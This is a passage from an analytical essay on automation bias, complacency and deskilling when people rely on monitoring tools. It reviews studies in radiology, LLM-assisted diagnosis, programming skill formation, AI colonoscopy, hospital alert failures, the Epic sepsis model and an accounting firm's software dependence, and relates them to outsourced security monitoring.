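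| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The results show that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it would in practice.

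In another experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians received the same incorrect advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A client may therefore be as likely to accept a mistaken report from a provider's analyst as one from the provider's software.

The main worry in security is an attack that produces no alert, and errors of omission are closer to that. Ten readers from the UK's breast-screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader detected 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers evidently took the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

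AI can leave patients better off overall even if readers miss more of the cancers it fails to flag. Suppose an AI flags 90 of every 100 cancers and misses ten. Treating the medians as averages, readers would find about seven of those ten unaided and about four with the AI. The AI's prompts would make up for that loss of roughly three if they helped readers find four more of the other 90. In MASAI, a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in the Swedish screening programme, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds, some of which the screeners would have missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). The eye-tracking study deliberately included many AI errors, so it is better evidence of how readers respond to an error than of how often patients come to harm.

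More recent trials have studied advice from language models, which give a diagnosis and a reason for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. Half received the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

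Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. The flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases. If it did no harm in the other three, the unadjusted difference of nearly 12 points implies a loss of about 23 points in the cases with errors. Consulting the model was voluntary, and about 70% of physicians in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

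The Pakistani trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study that made this comparison with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice reduced their accuracy to significantly below baseline. The Pakistani trial also had no group of untrained physicians, so although the course didn't make physicians immune to flawed advice, they might have done even worse without it.

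People don't always follow a model, though. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, so the physicians with access to it missed much of its potential benefit. They may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't measure which.

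A trial in real consultations also found no sign of automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes physicians wrote when patients had first used a chatbot with those written when patients had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, test ordering and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests that the physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. It doesn't show that they would have noticed a wrong one, because the researchers hadn't planted any errors.

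### Learning while the AI does the work

These experiments tested people who already knew how to do the task, but a client that outsources its monitoring will also hire people who have never done it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), part of a research programme at the AI company Anthropic, looked at what people learn from a new task when an AI can do it for them.

Fifty-two programmers took part in the experiment, nearly all with at least four years' experience. None had used Trio, a library that helps Python programs run several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web, and half also had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. All of them then took a 27-point quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood Trio's main concepts,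 could read code that used it and could find bugs.

The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is about 15% of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin report it as 17%. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, and if AI had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

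The gap was largest on debugging questions, likely because participants without AI got more practice at debugging during the tasks. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors and had to work out what had caused them, compared with one error for the typical participant with AI. Debugging is the quiz skill closest to monitoring, since both involve noticing that something has gone wrong and finding out why. A junior employee who sees only a provider's finished incident reports misses the same kind of practice.

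Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
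| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three about 69%. All 24 averaged about 51%, which implies an average of roughly 66% for the programmers without AI. Those who asked only about concepts therefore seem to have learned about as much as those without AI. The two who had AI write code and then questioned it scored higher, but two people are too few to show that AI can improve later unaided work.

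The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the table doesn't show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores. More curious or more capable programmers may have asked more questions. The main comparison, between people with and without AI, is stronger because Shen and Tamkin assigned people to those two groups at random.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and after a stricter warning about 25% still did. The researchers then switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to confirm that participants followed the rule. Employers that set aside time for practice without AI may also need to check that employees aren't using it.

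The quiz tested immediate learning, since it covered concepts that participants had used minutes before, as Anthropic noted in its summary, and nobody retested them weeks later. Participants also had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs had depended on it. However, Shen and Tamkin expect newer AI agents, which need less human involvement than a chat assistant, to reduce learning further. Participants who delegated everything to the chat assistant already scored far below those who asked about concepts.

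Other studies have tested people after taking the AI away. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wu and colleagues in which generative AI improved people's writing, such as performance reviews and welcome emails, but the improvement didn't carry over to later tasks they did alone. Wiles and colleagues found the same among consultants without technical training who used AI for data science, and compared the AI to an exoskeleton. In both studies, people failed to gain a lasting skill, which is different from losing one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, an April 2026 study, reported a more negative result, as its title indicates.

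*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in learning experiments, AI often improves immediate performance while later unaided ability stays flat or falls, and that the result depends heavily on how people interact with the tool. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. It argues that existing measurements mostly capture how people use the skills they have, and much less whether the next generation is acquiring them. Similarly, a client that tracks how many incidents its staff close but never tests what new recruits can do alone can't tell whether those recruits are learning.

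### Lost attention or lost skill

The attention and wrong-advice experiments mostly show complacency and automation bias. In the eye-tracking study, the same ten readers found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without it, so they still had the skill they failed to use with the AI. Participants in the flight simulation also noticed failures well when they had nothing else to do. The circuit-board study is less clear on this point because it compared different people and never tested the robot group without the robot, though people are unlikely to lose the ability to see a scratch in 90 minutes.

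In a later trial by the Pakistani team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Some physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of how far to trust the advice. They reasoned significantly better than those who saw the advice alone. This immediate improvement suggests that the others had skill they weren't using. But the ratings came from three other language models, so they also gave physicians new information about where the errors might be.

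*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. A client could therefore keep all its experienced staff and still overlook problems that its monitor misses.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment is evidence of skill failing to form. Their participants had never used Trio before, so they had no skill with it to lose, although the paper at one point describes the result as an "erosion" of understanding and debugging skill. For a client, the result is a warning about new recruits and provides little evidence about veteran analysts.

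None of these experiments shows that an established skill erodes, because none tested experienced people before and after a long period of delegation. The closest evidence is the colonoscopy study, which was observational.

No published trial appears to have tested security analysts without their AI tools after a period of using them. Sawyer and colleagues (2014) found that people get worse at detecting intrusions the longer they keep watch. That finding concerns attention during a task, so it doesn't show whether an analyst who has spent two years approving an AI's conclusions can still investigate an alert alone.

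### From a laboratory session to a long contract

Most of these sessions lasted less than two hours, while a monitoring contract may run for years. If skills fade slowly, short experiments will miss most of the effect. Cymek and colleagues also suspect people reduce their effort less in a laboratory, where they assume someone is studying their behaviour. At work, a person who has gone six months without finding an error has little reason to keep looking carefully.

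Other features of the experiments may exaggerate the danger. Dratsch and colleagues' fictitious AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and the first Pakistani trial put errors into half of the cases for one group. Participants also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, whereas a working radiologist may eventually learn that the software missed a cancer and trust it less afterwards. It is hard to predict how people would treat a monitor that made one error in a thousand. They would be misled less often overall, but each error might be more likely to mislead them because they would hardly ever have seen the monitor be wrong.

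Most of the experiments also tested people one at a time. A client's staff can ask each other for a second opinion, which might catch more errors, though the chemical-inspection experiment suggests that a second checker may be less careful when the first is good. None of the studies covered what happens when staff leave with years of knowledge of the system, when managers cut posts because the monitor seems to be doing well, or when a contract limits what staff can ask for.

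The participants could also see the evidence for themselves. The radiologists had the mammogram, the physicians had the full case, and the students could inspect every part of the circuit board, so when they missed something, it was in evidence they could see. A client whose provider holds the logs may have only the provider's report.

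## What has been observed in hospitals

Laboratory sessions are too short to show whether an experienced person loses a skill. Hospitals keep detailed records and have experienced staff who work with a monitor for months or years. But other things in a hospital also change over that time, and researchers can't hold them constant.

The best-studied case is colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, small growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer but can usually be removed during the procedure. AI tools analyze the same video and mark anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of how well an endoscopist searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

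### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI tool in colonoscopies between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the tool was automatically switched on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after AI was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

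Before they began using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

The two groups of patients differed, so the researchers also calculated an adjusted odds ratio. The odds are the number of patients with a detected adenoma divided by the number without. Before the AI was introduced, they were 226/569, or about 0.40. The adjusted ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), so for patients of the same sex and age group, the odds were about 31% lower afterward. From a starting rate of 28.4%, that means a drop to about 21.5%, which is slightly larger than the unadjusted fall.

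Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. There is no sign here that the doctors missed serious growths, but the numbers are too small to rule it out.

### Other explanations for the fall

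The centres were taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial in which the date of the appointment determined whether a patient had AI. Random dates could make that winter's AI and non-AI patients similar to each other, but not to the patients who came in the autumn, when no centre had AI. Some news reports said that the researchers had allocated patients to AI at random, which is true only of the comparison between the two winter groups. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it isn't clear whether the trial had randomised all of the later non-AI patients.

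Differences between the patients could therefore explain some of the fall. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), which should have raised the detection rate. But the later patients were slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62), and age mattered more than sex. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. The adjustment for age only separates patients under 60 from the rest, so it treats a 61-year-old and an 80-year-old the same. The researchers also had no record of why 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones had come for a colonoscopy.

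Workload changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers counted 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI. Patients from a waiting list may be less likely to have adenomas, and doctors with busier schedules may hurry. Doctors do most of the inspection while withdrawing the camera, so withdrawal times would show whether they hurried, but the study had no data on them, which Zhou considers an important gap.

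The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 procedures to the first period. Counts this close are surprising for four separate clinics, particularly as one of them started using AI 19 days before another. Budzyń and colleagues say that they included all eligible procedures and don't comment on the similarity, which may be a coincidence. If they in fact took about 200 from each centre, part of the apparent rise in workload is an artefact, and it matters how they chose the 200.

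The detection rate in colonoscopies with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth in relative terms. A fifth more than the later rate without AI, 22.4%, is about 27%, so the AI seems to have helped roughly as much as usual, but from a lower base. This could be because the doctors had become less attentive, whether or not they were using AI, or because the patients had fewer adenomas to find.

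The fall was also very uneven.

| Centre | Detection rate before AI | Rate without AI afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The two centres that started highest fell the most. One reason could be that they had more skill to lose. Another could be regression to the mean, since a centre that does unusually well in one period, partly through luck, will tend to do less well in the next. Without Centre 3, the overall fall is 4.5 points (95% confidence interval −9.5 to +0.6), which could be due to chance alone. The figures for individual doctors follow the same pattern. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%.

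Sánchez lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation, since the study compared one autumn with one winter. Budzyń and colleagues deliberately chose short periods because they thought experienced endoscopists' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, it is hard to believe that the AI eroded their skill. The 734 procedures with AI average about 39 per doctor, or perhaps 50 with a share of the excluded procedures. It would be odd if 50 procedures with AI undid what a doctor had learned from more than 2,000 without it.

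A change in attention could happen that quickly. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. In comments reported by The Hospitalist, they called the result "a genuine change in behavior". If the AI did cause the fall, complacency is therefore a more likely explanation than loss of skill, although the paper's title uses the word "deskilling".

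### Replies and later studies

The journal published several letters in response. In one with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a more favourable reading. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give more attention to other parts. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame for polyps and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it harmful only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study does not show that reallocation is already happening, as they claim, because nobody measured whether the doctors had become better at anything else.

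In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on, and took this to mean that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. That would explain missed polyps while the AI is running, but it would explain the Polish result only if the habit carried over to days when the AI is off.

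Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that only rigorous trials could show whether the effect is real. Their reply was more cautious than their comments to the press.

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each of these three phases, and together they did 5,013. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which Norway's national registry uses as a substitute for the adenoma detection rate. Doctors counted as experienced if they had previously done more than 1,000 colonoscopies.

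| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The experienced doctors did about as well after the AI as before it (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The inexperienced ones found more polyps while they had the AI, but didn't keep the improvement. Their 36.3% in the last phase was higher than their rate before the AI, but three of the weaker performers did only 14 to 25 procedures each in that phase, which raised the group's average. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for who did the procedures, the odds ratio was 1.03, practically no change.

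This result is reassuring, but it doesn't contradict the Polish one. As Pedersen and colleagues explain, Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors on days without AI while they were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If both results are right, the effect wears off once doctors stop using AI, which again suggests complacency, because doctors who know the AI isn't coming back have a reason to look carefully.

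The Norwegian doctors may also have been less at risk of losing skill, because they may never have relied on the AI. The experienced group found no more polyps with it than without it, and some doctors disliked its sound signal. The result is also compatible with some harm, since the lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss among the inexperienced doctors, who began the last phase well over a year after the first.

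A longer study from Japan has the same weakness. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half of one hospital's endoscopy rooms and tracked detection for three years. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, matched on patient characteristics. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. Those whose detection rate had been at least 25% before the AI continued to improve in the rooms without it, and the others stayed about the same. But the same doctors worked in both kinds of room, so the study can't show how they would have developed without any AI. Some members of the team had also helped develop the AI system, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) acknowledges. The editorial wrongly says that the fall in detection in the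 Polish study was mainly among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

The Japanese data led to a dispute about whether the detection rate is the right measure. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors had found more of the dangerous growths in the rooms without AI, and suggested that the AI distracts doctors with trivial polyps. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group reported rates of 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it for high-grade adenomas, and 1.8% and 0.7% for invasive cancers. They argued that doctors would see growths this large with or without AI, since the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so the patients in the two kinds of room had probably differed.

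The percentages in the reply don't match its counts. It lists 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, and 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. Each group had 2,356 patients, so the rates without AI should be 3.4% for high-grade adenomas and 1.3% for cancers, not the reported 4.6% and 1.8%. The reported percentages would fit if the researchers had divided by the number of growths found instead of the number of patients. In that case, an AI that finds many extra small polyps would lower the percentage of dangerous ones even if the doctor missed none. The counts of high-grade adenomas are nearly equal with and without AI. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, because a split that uneven would arise by chance only about once in 25 times.

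Budzyń and colleagues also suspected that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group, who use AI on other patients, have become worse without it. A much larger study by the US Veterans Health Administration avoided this problem by assigning whole facilities to AI or no AI. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on the study's more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Detection rose by four points at facilities with AI and fell slightly at those without, so AI helps even when the doctors in the comparison group have not been using it. The slight fall also shows that detection rates can drift downwards without any AI, and the Polish study had no way to subtract such a drift.

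Trainees risk never developing the skill at all. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports that an editorial on the American study warned that AI could be a crutch that hides a trainee's weakness until it is taken away. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors improved only temporarily, which fits this warning, although they didn't end up worse than they started. Doctors may learn more from using AI when they get feedback. *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026) studied the separate task of judging a polyp's type by eye and, going by its title, found an improvement. In that task, the laboratory later tells doctors whether they or the AI were right, but nobody tells them about a polyp that both they and the AI missed.

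In July 2026, a month after the Norwegian trial came out, Lenharo still wrote in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that evidence suggested deskilling was starting to happen in medicine. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) more fairly calls the colonoscopy studies inconsistent. Of the three studies, only the Polish one has found a decline, and it also had the most abrupt changes in patients and workload.

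### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

A hospital also has to notice when its monitoring system itself fails. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved an alert that reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can damage the thyroid. The rule behind the alert identified the drug by an internal code. When that code changed in another of the hospital's systems, the rule still checked for the old one.

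The alert stopped gradually. Patients whose records still contained the old code continued to trigger it, so it appeared less often as new patients replaced them. A doctor who saw the reminder a little less each month had no reason to suspect a fault. One of the researchers discovered the problem by luck years later, when the alert failed to appear during an attempted demonstration.

In the second case, somebody accidentally edited a rule that reminded doctors to test young children for lead, and those reminders stopped too. The other two failures made the system produce wrong alerts. A software upgrade set off many spurious ones, and a fault in an outside drug classification service led the system to recommend drugs such as aspirin for patients already taking one. Doctors could see these alerts and complain about them, but Wright and colleagues concluded that alerts that fail to fire are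 particularly hard to detect.

Brigham and Women's had developed its own record system and maintained the rules itself, so outsourcing can't explain why the amiodarone and lead alerts stopped without anyone noticing. It is a leading teaching hospital with specialists in this kind of software, so keeping monitoring in-house doesn't guarantee that a client will notice such failures. In-house control probably did help afterwards, because the researchers could search the rule, the drug codes and years of alert records to find the cause. A client whose supplier holds all three would have to ask the supplier for them.

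Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of those who responded, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction, and two-thirds experienced them at least once a year. These figures may be too high, because people who had experienced malfunctions may have been more likely to respond, or too low, because respondents could report only the malfunctions that somebody had found.

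### A purchased model that few had checked

The best-known case of a purchased monitor failing is a sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software. Many hospitals were using the model before independent researchers published a thorough test of it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its scores against 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system.

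Given two random stays, one with sepsis and one without, the model scored the stay with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Guessing at random would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the threshold Wong and colleagues examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Wong and colleagues measured how much the model added to what the staff already knew, which those figures don't show. They counted the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. There were 183, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. This count shows how many of the staff's misses the model caught, the same quantity that mattered in the earlier worked example, but with the roles reversed.

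The 2021 figures don't describe the current product, because Epic overhauled the model in 2022. The news outlet STAT reported that the company had begun to advise hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Test results for any version could still depend on which predictions are counted. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the original model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 62% of the time when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

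Part of the reason may be that the model used data that reflected the doctors' own suspicions, such as the tests and treatments they had ordered. A monitor like this looks accurate because the people it is meant to help are still alert. If doctors came to rely on it and ordered fewer tests on their own initiative, it would have less information to base its scores on and would become less accurate when they needed it more.

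Michigan did notice one failure of the model quickly. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital switched it off in April 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients and the model began to produce spurious alerts. As in Boston, the staff noticed that a monitor had become noisy, but it took a research project to find that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

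Most hospitals don't have a research team like Michigan's. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% used models from the supplier of their record software, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. The testing figures cover all the models a hospital used, not only purchased ones.

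Hospitals were more likely to test models if they built their own, had high operating margins, or belonged to a larger health system. Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity would predict the link between building and testing, since people who have built a model know how one can go wrong. But money could also explain it, because a rich hospital can afford to do both. The survey also covers only a single year, so it can't show whether a hospital that stopped building models would stop testing them.

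Hospitals' own reports suggest that testing has since become more common. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), from the US health department's technology office, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% said they tested it for accuracy, and 79% said they evaluated or monitored it after installation. A hospital can answer yes after checking one model once, so these figures don't show how many would notice a model that slowly got worse.

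### Heart monitoring from another site

Handing monitoring to others can also work well. Many patients outside intensive care wear electrodes that transmit their heart rhythm, but ward nurses have other duties and can't watch the screens all the time. The Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital group in Ohio, gave this work to technicians in an off-site central unit. *Association Between Off-site Central Monitoring Using Standardized Cardiac Telemetry and Clinical Outcomes Among Non–Critically Ill Patients* (Cantillon et al., 2016) covers 13 months in which the unit monitored about 99,000 patients.

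During that time, the hospital's emergency team went to 3,243 patients. In 979 of these cases, the patient's heart rate or rhythm had changed within the previous hour. The unit had detected the change and correctly notified the ward in 772 of those 979 cases (79%). The technicians also called the emergency team directly for 105 patients, and gave advance warning of 27 cardiac arrests. Staff restored circulation in 25 of those 27 patients.

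The hospital had also introduced standard criteria for deciding who needed monitoring. Compared with the 13 months before, the average number of monitored patients fell from 670 to 580, while the number of cardiac arrests hardly changed (126 before, 122 after).

These results show that a remote team can monitor patients, but not that it does so better than ward staff. Cantillon and colleagues did not compare the unit with wards where staff monitored their own patients over the same months. The new criteria may also explain why fewer patients were monitored, regardless of where the technicians worked. And because the Cleveland Clinic owned the unit, it could set the unit's rules, see its data and correct its mistakes. An outside company might not allow a client so much control.

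No one tested whether the ward nurses became worse at recognising a dangerous rhythm, either. The figures suggest that their vigilance still mattered. In 207 of the 979 cases, the emergency team came even though the unit gave no correct notification, so somebody else must have called it, most likely the ward staff. If remote monitoring had gradually made those nurses less watchful, some of these patients might have waited longer for help, with no change in the unit's 79%.

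### What hospital records could still settle

The well-documented failure of the amiodarone alert shows that a monitor can fail for years without anyone noticing. To find out whether outsourcing makes this more likely, researchers would need many cases, each with the date when the monitor failed and the date when somebody noticed, so that they could compare the delays at hospitals that maintain their own alerts with those at hospitals that buy them. Old alert logs often show when a monitor failed, since a sudden or gradual fall in the number of alerts is still visible years later. Searching the logs would also turn up failures that nobody had yet discovered, which a survey can't do.

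Skill is harder to observe, because a fall in performance could come from the doctors, the patients or the working day. The American veterans' study has nearly the right design. If some facilities with AI switched it off on random days, researchers could compare the change in their doctors' unaided detection with the change at facilities that never had AI, as in the direct test described earlier.

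That would show whether AI lowers unaided performance, but not whether the doctors had lost a skill or stopped using it. To find out, the researchers could show the same doctors recorded colonoscopies containing known polyps and tell them that no AI had checked the video. Doctors who missed polyps in the clinic but found them on the recordings would still have the skill.

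## What case studies and official inquiries show

Interviews and official inquiries follow what particular people knew, saw and did. They can help explain how people came to miss more and why nobody stopped it, which a falling detection rate doesn't show. The fullest account of an organisation losing its understanding of delegated work comes from an accounting firm.

### Seven years with a reliable program

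In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a Northern European firm of nearly 1,000 people, which they call AccComp. One of its units does the bookkeeping for other companies, including energy companies with a lot of equipment. AccComp is therefore an outsourcing provider, and its accountants had in turn handed part of their work to software.

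That part was accounting for fixed assets such as machinery, buildings and cars. A company spreads the cost of a machine over several years, but in AccComp's country the tax and accounting schedules often differ. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. It writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year, which is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years the client has deducted €43,750 for tax but written off only €20,000 in its accounts, and the accountant has to keep track of the €23,750 difference. A large client may own thousands of such items, and the rules change often. If nobody records the differences for a few years, it becomes hard to find where a mismatch began.

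Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then installed a specialised program, which the researchers call FAMSyst. Accountants entered the purchase prices and chose the depreciation methods. FAMSyst calculated everything else and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. The supplier updated the program when the law changed. The accountants were still legally responsible for the figures.

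FAMSyst followed rules that its developers had written and did not learn, although Rinta-Kahila and colleagues count both such software and machine learning as "cognitive automation". The case is therefore evidence about a conventional program, and one that rarely made mistakes. Accountants could press a key to see how it had reached a figure, but they seldom did.

AccComp's one precaution was to appoint a "key user", an accountant who attended outside courses and then taught colleagues about changes in the rules. The outside courses were optional for everyone else, and nobody tested what they knew. Amy, an accountant (all names are pseudonyms), recalled that she often stopped listening during the internal sessions because the software already handled what they covered.

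In 2015 AccComp's managers decided to move all the firm's accounting to a single system, which had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants went back to spreadsheets, and the key user, unhappy with the decision, left. Some months later the tax office and several clients began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the accountants hadn't fully realised that FAMSyst, the previous fixed-asset software, had been recording them. AccComp had to bring in consultants from FAMSyst's supplier to trace the missing amounts and correct the reports.

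AccComp's software worked until the firm withdrew it, and only then did the trouble begin. The firm also relied on outsiders to notice the errors. Some of its clients could still see that a balance sheet looked wrong, even though they had outsourced their accounting.

### How reliance fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use a diagram of feedback loops, adapted from the management writer Peter Senge, to explain what happened. People can lighten a burdensome task by doing it attentively until it becomes easy, which takes years, or by giving it to a machine, which helps immediately. But relying on the machine gradually undermines their efforts to master the task.

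At AccComp, relying on FAMSyst saved time and caused no visible errors, so the accountants became complacent. Sue, who had worked there for 15 years, said that "there was no danger, because [FAMSyst] worked". The accountants stopped following how the program reached its figures, keeping up with tax law, and checking the finished reports. When the tax office sent questions, an accountant called Mary pasted the program's suggested answers into her replies.

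As the accountants became less attentive, they forgot things they had known and didn't keep up with rule changes. This made the work harder to do by hand, which gave them even more reason to leave it to FAMSyst.

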